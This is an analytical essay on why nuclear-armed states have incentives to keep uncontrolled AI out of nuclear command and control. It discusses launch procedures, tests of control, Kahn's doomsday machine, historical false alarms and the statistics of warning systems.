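# Why states have incentives to keep uncontrolled AI out of nuclear decision-making

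## Nuclear command and the argument for restraint

Nuclear command and control consists of the people, procedures, sensors and communications a state uses to decide on nuclear use and carry out the decision. Nine states have nuclear weapons: China, France, India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. All nine have shown interest in bringing recent forms of artificial intelligence into their armed forces, according to the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2024), though most of their plans for nuclear forces are secret.

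Nuclear-armed states distrust one another on most things, but none of them gains from a weapon that fires when no government wants it to. The argument is that rivals therefore share an interest in keeping uncontrolled mechanisms out of the decision to launch. A mechanism is uncontrolled if it can act against the will of those responsible for it, or if they cannot stop it once it is active. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. It is harder to say whether the shared interest is strong enough to hold anyone to such a statement, and the answer depends on what a nuclear decision consists of.

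### What the weapons are for

Deterrence means persuading an adversary not to attack by threatening a response it would find unbearable. Among nuclear-armed states, the threat rests on the second strike, nuclear retaliation by a state that has already been attacked. An attacker can try to prevent a second strike by destroying the weapons before they can be launched. It can also try decapitation, an attack meant to kill the leaders or cut their communications before they can order retaliation.

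Missile silos are easy to find, unlike submarines at sea, so a state with missiles in silos has an incentive to fire them before it loses them. Launch on warning means firing after sensors report an attack but before warheads land. US officials tend to call this "launch under attack", a term that Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) describe as misleading in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, because the missiles would leave before any attacking warhead had exploded. The alternative is to "ride out" the attack, which, as Dumbacher explains in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, means absorbing the strike and responding with whatever survives. Riding out gives leaders time to find out whether the warning was real, but if it was, they will have let nuclear weapons explode on their own territory. US policy allows the president to do either.

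A command system therefore has two jobs. The Pentagon's handbook, which the Congressional Research Service quotes, requires it to let the president authorise nuclear use in a crisis and to prevent unauthorised or accidental use. These jobs are in tension, because a shorter path to an authorised launch leaves less room to catch a mistaken one. Both jobs matter to deterrence. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* on the subject points out that deterrence depends on reliable control over the weapons as well as on having them.

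### From sensor report to launch

Command arrangements differ widely between states, and most are opaque. Outsiders know the American system best. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate that it consists of some 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) reconstructs how a decision would pass through the American system, based partly on interviews with a former head of US Strategic Command, which is responsible for nuclear forces.

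Suppose Russia fires long-range missiles at the United States. They take about 30 minutes to arrive; missiles from submarines near the coast might take half that. Infrared satellites detect the heat of the rocket engines almost at once and send the data to ground stations, which pass it to command centres in Colorado, Nebraska and the Pentagon. Duty teams give their commanders a first judgement of how confident they are that the attack is real. Ground radars in Greenland, Britain, Alaska, California and Massachusetts, which can detect the missiles roughly ten minutes after launch, must then confirm it. Radar and infrared sensors work on different physical principles, so a single fault is unlikely to cause a false alarm in both.

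Officers then bring in increasingly senior people, ending with the president, though in a massive surprise attack they would probably call the president straight away. In the emergency conference that follows, participants assess what is happening. Once the president wants to discuss nuclear options, it becomes a formal decision conference run by the Pentagon's command centre. A military aide who follows the president everywhere carries the "football", a briefcase containing a book of ready-made strike plans. The president can pick one, ask planners for another if time allows, or wait. The president alone has launch authority, the power to order the use of nuclear weapons, and doesn't need anyone else's agreement. Analysts cited by the Congressional Research Service estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to absorb this information and decide. The decision could come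 before data from the radars arrives.

After that, little can slow the launch. The president confirms his identity with a code on a card. The command centre turns the order into an encrypted message of about 150 characters and can send it within a minute. Launch crews check the message's codes against those in their safes and turn their keys. Each squadron of 50 land-based missiles has five crews of two officers, and two crews are enough to launch the missiles even if the other three refuse. Land-based missiles can leave as little as two minutes after the order arrives, while submarine missiles take about fifteen. Knight-Boyle notes that nobody can disarm the missiles or call them back after launch.

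Not every nuclear decision would be this hurried. A president considering using nuclear weapons first during a conventional war would have no incoming missiles to race against, and the officers receiving the order would have time to ask questions. Shanahan (2025), a US lieutenant general, allows in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that leaders may have days or weeks in some cases. The hurried case matters more for AI, because shortage of time is one of the main reasons for wanting a machine.

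### Fixed rules and trained systems

Software has been part of this sequence since the Cold War. The established kind follows rules that developers write to specify when the program takes each action. A warning program might flag any heat source that stays above a set brightness for a set number of seconds and follows the path of a missile. An engineer can read the rule and predict what the program will do with a given input, but someone has to rewrite the rules whenever the world changes.

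Machine learning models learn from examples instead of following rules written by people. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's numerical values, called parameters, until its outputs match the expected ones across a large body of data. The model then applies those parameters to new data. SIPRI notes that some models keep changing their parameters after deployment. Machine learning works far better than written rules on images, speech and noisy signals, but often nobody can tell from the parameters what rule a model has learned.

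AI models also need examples to train on, and there have been very few nuclear crises. A warning model would presumably have to learn what an attack looks like from missile tests and simulations. Dumbacher, who worked on the American side of the 2024 statement while in government, considers the shortage of good data a notable obstacle. Older automated systems can fail too. In 1983 the Soviet Union's partially automated Oko warning system malfunctioned and reported American missiles that did not exist.

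The table's middle column follows SIPRI's account of rule-based software in nuclear forces. The right-hand column draws mostly on the uses that Su and colleagues discuss, and adds the use that the argument for restraint is mainly about.

| Stage | Fixed-rule software at work | Where machine learning could enter |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Identifies a missile launch and its path, for people to validate | Spotting attacks or unusual activity in large streams of data |
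| Assessment | Merges data from different sensors | Sorting intelligence and estimating what is going on |
| Consultation | Keeps communication paths open | Recommending courses of action to leaders |
| Order | Transmits launch orders securely | Issuing the order |
| Launch | Helps to aim and guide missiles | Finer guidance and quicker changes of target |

Decision support systems detect, sort, predict or recommend, but do not themselves order a launch. It is unclear how much of this work trained software already does. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (September 2025) describes automation and AI as having been integral to nuclear operations for decades. Shanahan wrote in the same month that he saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its command systems. These statements are consistent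 if he meant only newer, trained AI. But his article also quotes the head of Strategic Command telling the Senate that the command would use AI and machine learning "to enable and accelerate decision-making", which sounds like such an intention.

The boundary between nuclear command systems and other military systems is blurry. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 nuclear command systems, and many more intelligence and conventional systems feed into them. Shanahan worries that leaders may not know when trained software in one of those other systems has shaped the information they see.

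### The argument in four premises

Su, Chernavskikh and Wan (2025), in *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, take it as given that reducing nuclear risk is in the collective interest of all states. Getting from there to actual restraint takes more steps. What follows is a reconstruction, from pieces that officials and researchers offer separately:

1. Some AI mechanisms cannot be fully controlled.
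2. An unwanted launch would be ruinous for the owner of the weapon as well as for the rival.
3. What the mechanism offers is worth less than this risk, or the state can get it in a safer way.
4. Rivals can recognise each other's restraint well enough to keep it up.

Therefore nuclear-armed states will restrain themselves from giving such mechanisms a part in nuclear decisions.

The argument for restraint is strongest for launch authority. Chris McGuire, who worked on nuclear policy at the State Department and later served at the White House, says in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that people sometimes misstate the idea as "no AI" anywhere in nuclear command. He calls that "profoundly wrong", because he expects AI to be hugely useful in early warning, but he says the decision to use nuclear weapons must stay with the president. Shanahan likewise thinks that automated launch is relatively easy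 to forbid and that the indirect influence of AI on leaders is the harder problem. Decision support offers larger benefits and still leaves a person to decide whether to use the weapon, so it is much less clear that the risks outweigh the benefits.

The word "some" in premise 1 matters because nobody needs to doubt a fixed-rule program that forwards a message. Shanahan is concerned about several trained models feeding one another, so that errors spread and behaviour appears that nobody programmed, and about software agents that act across networks without direct human intervention. He argues that it is far harder to enforce what such an agent must not do than to direct it towards a task. A wrong output that nobody can stop in time is enough to satisfy the premise, even if the machine has no aims of its own.

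The claim that an unwanted launch would ruin the state that owns the missiles is the hardest of the four to deny. A rival's sensors can detect the missiles but can't show whether the launch was intended, and a rival that practises launch on warning may fire back before the first warhead lands.

Much of the disagreement is over premise 3. The reasoning behind the Soviet system Perimeter was that an enemy would gain much less from killing a state's leaders if a mechanism could retaliate after their deaths. A state whose submarines can survive an attack has a safer way to deter such a strike, but a state that doubts its submarines or its communications may not. According to the introduction to ChinaTalk's discussion, the United States has no need of an automated chain of command "but Russia does". If that is right, the premise could hold for one rival and fail for the other. The effect of AI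 on risk is also disputed. CNA, a research organisation that studied the matter for the US State Department, identified ways AI in nuclear operations could raise the risk of nuclear war and ways it could lower it.

Premise 4 is disputed because software is easy to hide. A satellite can photograph a silo but not the program in a command centre. Pranay Vaddi, formerly the senior arms control official on the US National Security Council, told ChinaTalk that how each country brings AI into its military is "a well-kept secret". *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines the US rules for missile warning, including the procedures for handling errors, and urges nuclear-armed states to share such procedures. A rival could then learn something about how carefully the other side treats an alarm, but could not confirm that a given program is absent.

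The argument may not always need premise 4. If a state would be worse off with the mechanism whatever its rival did, its restraint is self-enforcing and it has no reason to check on the rival. Recognition matters where a rival's hidden adoption would change the state's calculation. Su and colleagues think it might, because fear of being left behind may push a state towards more automation in its own nuclear forces.

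### Three conclusions of different strength

The claim that states will restrain themselves can mean several things. In its weakest form, it means that they have a reason to. This version requires only the first three premises, and it can be true even if governments act foolishly. A government can have an excellent reason for restraint and still overlook it, or let a military service talk it out of restraint.

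A stronger version is that states will promise restraint. Promises are easy to observe but may require little sacrifice. McGuire recalls suggesting in mid-2021, while at the White House, that the United States should say it would not use AI for nuclear decisions. Defense Department officials found the idea weird and wondered why anyone would do such a thing. He told ChinaTalk that the commitment got into the 2022 review of nuclear policy almost because the department had "bigger fish to fry". A pledge to give up something nobody wants is still worth having, but it is poor evidence of what a state would do if it later wanted that thing.

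The strongest version of the argument is that states will keep their restraint under pressure, which requires its premises to stay true when circumstances worsen. Su and colleagues warn that states' positions may shift as strategic priorities change, especially if states come to want forces that respond at machine speed. They point to May 2025, when India fired BrahMos cruise missiles at Pakistan and one struck an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said afterwards that the country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. Su and colleagues think this gives Pakistan a significant incentive to use AI to speed up its nuclear-related response. The incentive is for faster warning and assessment, and Pakistan could in principle keep a human in the loop, a person who must approve any action the system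 takes. But a person with half a minute has little time to do anything except accept the system's assessment.

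## What it means to control a weapon mechanism

The first premise of the argument for restraint is that nobody can fully control some AI mechanisms. Whether that is true depends on what counts as control. For a mechanism that launches weapons, or helps to launch them, control means passing four tests:

1. The mechanism acts when the authority wants it to.
2. It does not act otherwise.
3. The authority can stop it after activation.
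4. Outsiders cannot direct it.

The authority is whoever can authorise a launch under the state's own rules. In India, for example, it is the political council of the Nuclear Command Authority, which Su and colleagues describe as the only body that can authorise nuclear use.

A missile that stays in its silo when the president orders a launch has failed one of the four tests, but it hasn't done anything against anyone's will. It is a bad deterrent rather than an uncontrolled mechanism. A mechanism is uncontrolled only if it fails one of the other three tests.

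No state can recall a missile in flight, so an authority can stop a weapon mechanism only if it can switch the mechanism off between activation and launch. That period could last years for a computer left running in peacetime, or seconds for one turned on in a crisis. Shanahan notes that American doctrine defines nuclear command to include decisions to terminate, destroy or disable weapons as well as to use them.

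The obvious outside threat is an enemy who breaks into the network. An enemy could also corrupt the data used to train a model, skewing its outputs long before a crisis. The attacker could also be a third party who would benefit from a launch that serves neither rival. Su and colleagues report that Chinese and American experts, meeting to discuss cyber risks, worried that third parties might attack command systems to provoke a conflict.

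Predictability is separate from control. A drifting naval mine is predictable, since it explodes when a ship hits it, but the navy that laid it can't choose which ship. Software that proposes routes for cruise missiles might surprise its operators every day without creating a control problem, because they can reject its proposals.

Predictability still matters as evidence, because engineers who can't predict a mechanism can't be sure beforehand that it will stay inactive when it should. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, points out that machine learning can give a statistical account of why an output followed from the data, but not a causal one. Even thousands of successful trials therefore leave doubt about untested inputs. Shanahan quotes a warning from Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, that complex and opaque technologies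 will produce "accidents, emergent effects, and sabotage". Better prediction would help with accidents and emergent effects, but preventing sabotage means keeping outsiders out.

### The always/never dilemma

Leaders want nuclear weapons that always work when they order a launch and never go off when they don't. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the always/never dilemma, because measures that make an ordered launch more certain also tend to make an unwanted launch more likely, and measures that guard against an unwanted launch tend to make an ordered one less certain.

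Permissive action links, which prevent anyone from arming or launching a weapon without the right code, are a simple example of control. They stop a thief or a rogue crew, but they also stop a loyal crew if an enemy strike has killed everyone who could send the code. Giving crews the codes in advance solves that problem but brings back the risk of unauthorized use.

Control over a weapon depends heavily on what happens when no message arrives. *Herman Kahn* (Wohlstetter, 2010), a collection of extracts from the American nuclear strategist, cites a 1958 press report about US bombers. Crews would fly to a holding point and go on to their targets only if they received "additional, unequivocal orders", which only the president could give. Under this rule, a crew with a broken radio would not attack, and the air force would lose the use of one bomber. If crews were instead told to attack unless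 recalled, an enemy could not prevent the attack by jamming their radios, but a broken radio could start a war.

An off switch has a similar drawback. At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, major technology companies made a commitment that commentators have described as a kill switch for dangerous models. Su and colleagues suggest that this kind of shutdown mechanism could serve as a fail-safe in nuclear systems. It would make an unwanted launch less likely, but an enemy who learned to operate it could disarm the state without firing a shot. The switch would therefore need to be as well protected as the weapons.

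Trained warning systems involve a similar trade-off. Such a system might give each set of sensor readings a score and raise an alarm when the score is above a cut-off. Lowering the cut-off catches more real attacks but also produces more false alarms. Engineers can improve the model, but for any given model somebody has to decide whether a missed attack or a false alarm is worse.

Kahn thought nuclear powers should lean heavily towards "never". He wanted them to be so afraid of accidental war that they would accept high peacetime costs and "substantial degradations of capability" to avoid it. Wohlstetter also reports that Kahn found most people preferred a force that was vulnerable to a clever attack but safe from accidents over an invulnerable force with a 1 per cent risk of accidental war. The choice was hypothetical, and leaders who expected an attack that week might choose differently.

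The dilemma usually holds, but some changes avoid it. More accurate sensors reduce both missed attacks and false alarms. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* observes that a state could, without changing any software, get rid of its silo-based missiles. It would then have no need to launch them on warning, which would remove much of the danger from a false alarm. The article also argues that AI could strengthen human control in some settings and mentions access to the weapons as a security priority.

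### In, on and out of the loop

Soldiers and diplomats usually describe control by where the human stands in relation to a "loop" of sensing, deciding and acting. A human in the loop must approve before the system acts. A human on the loop watches the system act by itself and can intervene. If nobody can approve or intervene, the human is out of the loop.

The terms "human in the loop" and "human on the loop" cover only part of the four tests. Requiring human approval can prevent unwanted action, and human supervision can stop action that has already begun, but neither deals with outsiders. Supervision also gives little control in practice if the system acts faster than the supervisor can.

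Su and colleagues find that states have no shared definition of "human in the loop", "human on the loop", "human control" or "meaningful human control". One state may take human control to mean that a person must approve a launch, while another takes it to mean that a person can object to one. If the officer responsible is distracted and doesn't respond, the launch goes ahead only under the second definition.

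The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about conventional weapons that select and attack targets by themselves, which states have discussed at the United Nations since 2014. The International Committee of the Red Cross proposed that humans should keep significant control over both selecting and attacking targets. A 2024 UN report summarised what states thought necessary. People should have enough information about the weapon and the situation to comply with international law. They should also be able to exercise judgement, limit the targets, area, duration and scale of an operation, change its objectives, and interrupt or deactivate the system.

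Nuclear-armed states differ in how much human control they accept. Russia considers the word "meaningful" inappropriate, along with any discussion of "forms and degrees of human involvement". Britain says the human role will vary with the weapon and the circumstances. The United States mostly avoids the word "control" for conventional weapons and asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment". In the US view, "human in the loop" is misleading because it suggests somebody steers the weapon all the way from launch to impact. Yet in its 2022 nuclear policy, the United States promises to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decision.

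It isn't obvious how much that promise covers. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* describes a hypothetical chain of command with no people in it, running from satellite and radar data to a confident recommendation to the national leader. The leader still has to approve, so there is technically a human in the loop, but the leader knows only what the chain has supplied about the supposed attack. The article says it is unclear whether "the loop" includes the assessment of warning data or only the final decision. Su and colleagues find that no state has fully specified which actions must remain under human control.

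The article's reason for preferring "meaningful human control", even without a firm definition, is that the phrase at least makes people ask what the human is there to do. That seems right, but nobody can show that a state has broken a promise if the key term in it has no agreed meaning.

### Four mechanisms

To make the tests easier to judge, the table applies them to three plausible mechanisms and one thought experiment, Kahn's doomsday machine, in which a computer destroys all human life if enough nuclear bombs explode over the United States.

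| Mechanism | Acts when wanted | Inactive otherwise | Can be stopped | Closed to outsiders | Predictable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-rule retaliation computer, no recall | Yes, if its sensors survive | Only if the rule fits every situation | No | No, if others can create the trigger | Mostly |
| Officer with pre-delegated authority | Usually | Depends on the officer's judgement | Only while communications work | Open to deception | Partly |
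| Trained warning system, human approval | Yes, unless it misses the attack | Formally, yes | Yes, if there is time | Open to manipulated data | Poorly |
| Kahn's doomsday machine | Yes, barring errors | Only if the rule fits every situation | No | No, if others can create the trigger | Mostly |

Suppose a retaliation computer is programmed to launch a state's missiles after five nuclear explosions on its territory. Even if it follows that rule perfectly, the rule reflects what the leaders wanted when they approved it. If the explosions turned out to be an accident, or an attack by a country other than the expected enemy, the leaders might want to hold fire but be unable to stop the launch. Announcing the rule would help deter the enemy, but it would also let any third party with five nuclear bombs deliberately trigger a war between the two countries.

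Pre-delegation, which gives subordinates launch authority in advance for use under stated conditions, may not involve any software. An admiral with orders to fire if the capital is destroyed has to judge whether silence from the capital means a nuclear strike or a broken transmitter. The leaders can withdraw the authority while they can still reach the admiral, but the arrangement is meant for when they can't. An enemy might also forge messages, and Shanahan warns about fake audio and video of political and military leaders. Unlike the retaliation computer, the admiral can notice that the situation is not the one the orders were written for.

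The warning system is the least predictable of the four, but it does best on control. It cannot launch anything, and a false alarm leads to a launch only if a person accepts it. The danger is that someone will accept one. In November 1979 somebody loaded a training tape into an operational American warning computer, which then reported an attack. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* argues that an AI system combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have treated the attack as real, because a realistic tape supplies the same data as a real attack. Spotting the mistake required other information. This argument assumes that the tape replaced everything the system received. A system with its own connection to the radars might have detected that their data conflicted with the tape.

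If a leader had believed the alarm and ordered retaliation, the weapons would have done what the authority wanted and the mechanism would have passed all four tests, but the war would still have been a mistake. The tests measure obedience, so they can't detect a wrong order based on bad information. The UN report's requirement for sufficient information addresses this gap. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can lead to such an order even when the weapons appear fully controlled.

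### Kahn's doomsday machine

*Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (Kahn, 2014), a magazine's abridgement of a chapter Kahn published in 1960, describes a device that might cost $10 billion and lie thousands of feet underground. A computer connects it to hundreds of sensors around the United States. If five nuclear bombs explode over the country, the computer sets the device off and everybody on Earth dies. Kahn was not proposing to build the device, which, according to the magazine's introduction, dramatised the common view of the time that any nuclear war would be automatic and total.

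Wohlstetter lists the qualities Kahn thought a good deterrent should have: it should be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, non-accident-prone and controllable. The doomsday machine does very well on some of these, and Kahn accepted that it maximised the chance that deterrence would work. He rejected it because it was not controllable enough. Deterrence might still fail, and then the machine "kills too many people and kills them too automatically", with no chance for anyone to intervene. For example, a machine that halved the chance of war but made the war ten times as deadly would multiply the expected deaths by five.

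Kahn then considered the device without its computer. He thought that even if leaders could control it reliably, it would still not be controllable enough, because no government would spend billions of dollars to give a few people power over the life of everyone in the world. This idea of control is broader than the one in the four tests. A doomsday device with a human operator and excellent locks would pass all four, but Kahn's objection is that nobody should hold such power, however good the mechanism is.

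Kahn also described a "Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine", whose computer would have enough information about world affairs to punish lesser offences. The United States would publish a list of acts forbidden to the Soviet Union and blow up the world if the computer detected one. Recognising a forbidden provocation takes more interpretation than counting five nuclear explosions, so a designer might now be tempted to use a trained model for it. Kahn also expected the Soviets to rush to build their own machine and publish their own list, and the first item on each list would probably forbid the other side's machine. The two machines together would be a disaster even if each computer followed its rules perfectly.

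Kahn was surprised by how unanimously people rejected the doomsday machine. He had been wary of mentioning it in case "some colonel" wrote an official requirement for one. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on American nuclear war plans, writes that Kahn was sure in 1961 that neither superpower had built such a system or ever would, mainly because both had too much to lose. That reason does not apply to everyone, and Wohlstetter quotes Kahn worrying about future powers "desperate or ambitious enough to gamble all".

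The unanimity may not extend to less extreme devices, either. Kahn's "Homicide Pact Machine" would automatically ensure that an attack destroyed both sides and nobody else, roughly as the retaliation computer in the table would. He thought it had many of the same drawbacks in a milder form, and that the idea was so dangerous because some people no longer found it bizarre.

### Automated and uncontrolled

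"Automated" and "uncontrolled" therefore mean different things. A program that forwards a launch order runs automatically and can pass every test, while an admiral with pre-delegated authority can fail several of them even when no computer is involved. Showing that a state has automated part of its nuclear command thus does little to establish premise 1 unless someone also identifies which test the mechanism fails. The case for calling a mechanism uncontrolled is strongest for a trained model that could start a launch by itself, because its engineers could not show in advance that it would stay inactive when it should, or that nobody had tampered with what it learned.

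The retaliation computer also limits the premise, because its builders could have included a means of recall and chose not to. A state might make that choice because, as the economist Thomas Schelling argued in his work on commitment, a threat can be more believable when the person making it cannot back down. Warning such a state that it could not stop the machine would be useless, since the state intended this.

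A state that chose not to have an off switch on its retaliation machine would still want to control what triggers it. It would want the machine to retaliate only after a real attack, and it would not want a terrorist or a hostile third country to be able to set it off. A trained system would be harder to trust than a fixed rule on both counts.

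## Why a state has its own reasons to keep control

Even if a rival connected a trained model to its missiles, a state would still have most of its reasons not to do the same. The state's own cities would suffer if the model fired by mistake, its leaders would lose a power they value, its engineers could not test the model properly, and an intruder might set the model off or disable it.

The most obvious reason is the risk of retaliation. An accidental launch is unlikely to destroy many of a rival's weapons, so the rival could strike back with the rest. The state could call to explain, but the rival's leaders would have to believe the explanation while warheads were on their way. An accident would be even more dangerous for the state if the rival had automated its retaliation, because the rival's leaders might believe the explanation and still be unable to stop the strike.

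Leaders also tend to like being in charge, and AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) bases much of its case that no government will hand over the launch decision on this. An elected leader who proposed doing so could expect public outrage, and authoritarian leaders are even less inclined to share power. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who is also the Communist Party's general secretary, can order a launch. The commentary also cites a study of over 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which were for AI in nuclear decisions. This is weak evidence, since a government would be unlikely to advertise such a project. The argument that leaders want to stay in charge is stronger, but it applies only to leaders who expect to be alive and able to communicate with their forces when the decision comes.

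### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

A mechanism that launches on warning can be no more reliable than the warning it receives. In 1979 NORAD, the joint American and Canadian warning command, analysed satellite and radar data and sent the results to three other command posts, including one at the Pentagon and one at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. When the data looked odd, duty officers conferred by telephone. If a threat seemed possible, they called a "threat assessment conference" of more senior officers. The next step would have brought in the president. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report to the Senate, found that duty officers held 147 conferences about possible threats to North America between January 1979 and June 1980. Four led to threat assessment conferences, and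 none went on to involve the president.

Two of the four alarms began with real objects. On 3 October 1979 a radar misidentified a falling rocket body as a missile from a submarine off Oregon. The Pentagon telephoned Colonel William Odom, military assistant to the national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, at four in the morning. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), the call made him wonder how to use "the remaining four or five minutes". In March 1980 Soviet forces launched four missiles from near the Kuril Islands in training, and one seemed to threaten an unusual area.

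On 9 November 1979 NORAD's screens showed a mass attack, including more than 200 missiles from submarines. Software for testing the computers with a simulated attack had somehow got onto the live display, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), though Pentagon briefings had led the press to blame a wrongly loaded training tape. Ten fighters took off, and so did the president's airborne command post, without him aboard. Defence Secretary Harold Brown wrote an explanation for President Carter, which Odom (1979) forwarded in *NORAD False Alarm*. Within a minute, officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon had noticed anomalies that a real attack could not have produced. The satellites and radars were working normally but had detected no missiles. The officers judged the attack false in under six minutes. Brown assured Carter that nobody had raised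 the alert level of any nuclear force, though Kimball (2019) writes that bombers and missiles went on full alert.

A faulty 46-cent chip caused the alarm of 3 June 1980. NORAD constantly tested its lines by sending the other posts a message in the format of a real attack report, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos. Strategic Air Command's screen showed two submarine-launched missiles and, eighteen seconds later, 200. Its officers telephoned NORAD, which had detected nothing, but they still sent bomber crews to start their engines. Brown also told Carter that the Pentagon's screen later showed 220 land-based missiles, all of which had supposedly landed already (US Department of Defense, *False Missile Alert*, 1980).

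Hart and Goldwater found that every command post had decided within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected no missiles, the numbers did not follow a pattern expected from an attack, and different posts were seeing different attacks. The Pentagon's duty officer still called a threat assessment conference, and the Pacific commander's airborne command post took off. Three days later NORAD deliberately reproduced the fault, and Strategic Air Command again sent its crews to start their engines.

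In September 1983, a Soviet computer falsely reported an American missile launch, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of the bunker near Moscow that checked warnings from new satellites. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, suggest that high clouds over a missile base in Montana had reflected sunlight into the satellite's infrared sensors. This can happen only near the equinox, when the sun, the missile fields and the satellite line up.

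Petrov had several reasons to doubt the alarm. He believed the United States would start a war only with a massive attack, and Chatham House's *12 Times We Came Close to Using Nuclear Weapons* (2016) adds that the system could not identify the missiles' trails. Ground radar, which he trusted more than the satellites, had not confirmed the launches either, although it would have picked up missiles only some time after launch. He told his commander that the alarm was false, but he was far from certain. In the Los Angeles Times' *Russian who ‘saved the world’ recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015), he says he had no time to consider whether he might start a world war, only whether the computer was reliable.

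### How close they came

Hart and Goldwater concluded that "in no way" had the June 1980 alarms brought the United States close to nuclear war. The American alarm that seems to have come closest to reaching the president is one Brzezinski described to Robert Gates, a White House colleague who later became defence secretary. Brzezinski said that Odom woke him at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back, and he was a minute from telephoning Carter when he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates the incident to November 1979, but Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980.

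Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, doubts that Petrov prevented a war. "Nobody would've pressed the button," he says in Korducki (2025), *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon*. The alarm went automatically to higher command centres, and the leadership would at first have done no more than issue a preliminary command that made a launch order possible. Soviet leaders would have fired only after nuclear explosions on their own soil. But the encyclopedia article *Stanislav Petrov* quotes Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear strategy, as expecting that leaders with a couple of minutes to decide "would make a decision to retaliate". Blair's view relies on how frightened people behave. Podvig's account of the procedure seems the better guide to that night, since Petrov sat several layers below anyone who could order a launch.

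Other studies of nuclear close calls also disagree about what kept them harmless. Tertrais (2017), in *“On the brink”—really?*, reviewed 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents and judged that they ranged from "not-so-close" to "very distant", because the people in charge were nearly always careful. An earlier Chatham House study credits luck and individuals who disobeyed protocol. Bennett warns that secrecy leaves the list of close calls incomplete, so the true number is presumably higher. A launch mechanism without people would lose the protection they provided in these incidents, whether by being careful or by disobeying protocol.

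### How much an alarm proves

Even if a warning system detects almost every attack, most of its alarms can be false. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a real attack comes on 1 day in 10 million, and that the system almost never misses one but gives a false alarm on 1 day in 1 million. Over 10 million days there will be about one real alarm and ten false ones, so only about 9% of alarms (1 in 11) will be real. The share is this low because real attacks are much rarer than false alarms, and better detection can't help because the system already catches nearly every attack.

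If a system has a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm each day, the chance of at least one in 30 years, or about 10,950 days, is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,950, which is about 1.1%. If the system had launch authority, that would also be the chance of an accidental nuclear war. According to Kahn, most people would refuse roughly that risk even in exchange for an invulnerable force. The invented false-alarm rate is very optimistic, since the United States held four threat assessment conferences in 18 months, or one every 137 days.

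Officers who are unsure whether an alarm is real look for a second source. Suppose they check with radars that detect 99% of real attacks and detect nothing in 99% of false alarms. The last column of the table shows the probability that the attack is real if the radars detect nothing.

| Situation | Real attack, per day | False alarm, per day | Alarm is real | Still real if radars are silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
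| Peacetime | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1 million | 9% | 0.1% |
| Tension | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 million | 91% | 9% |
| Severe crisis | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million | 99% | 50% |
| Severe crisis, more false alarms | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 0.1% |

If radars detect no missiles in peacetime, a warning of attack is almost certainly false, but in a severe crisis the same radar result leaves even odds that the attack is real. This makes the record of 1979 less reassuring, because the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* attributes some of the early scepticism about the warning to low tension between the superpowers.

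The bottom row shows why alarms may not become more reliable in a crisis. Rivals move forces and hold exercises, which creates more activity that sensors can mistake for an attack, and engineers may set the system to react to fainter signals. If false alarms increase at least as fast as the danger of attack, an alarm is no more likely to be real than it was before the crisis.

A computer could do this arithmetic as well as any officer, but someone has to enter how likely an attack was before the alarm. No sensor measures that, because it depends on what the other government wants and fears. If frightened leaders put the chance at 1 in 10,000 when it is really 1 in 10 million, they will think an alarm is 99% likely to be real when the true figure is 9%, and a computer using their estimate will make the same error.

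### No wars to learn from

No two nuclear-armed states have fought a nuclear war, so engineers have no real example on which to train or test a model. They do have plenty of data on harmless events. Hart and Goldwater counted 3,703 routine conferences in 18 months about events that were neither threatening nor ambiguous, and Forden and colleagues describe an "enviable database" of natural phenomena that the Russians built up after 1983. A model could learn a great deal from such records about what is not an attack. Simulated attacks, however, contain only what their designers thought to include, and designers can misjudge even the problems they anticipate. The designers of the Soviet satellites chose a viewing angle to keep sunlight out of the sensors, but reflected sunlight still caused a false alarm in 1983.

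Showing by testing that false alarms are rare enough also takes a long time. If a system runs for n days without a false alarm, statisticians can be 95% confident only that its false-alarm rate is below about 3/n per day. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1 million per day would take 3 million days without a false alarm, or about 8,200 years. Engineers can run simulated days much faster, but they would then be measuring the false-alarm rate in the simulation, which may differ from the rate in real use.

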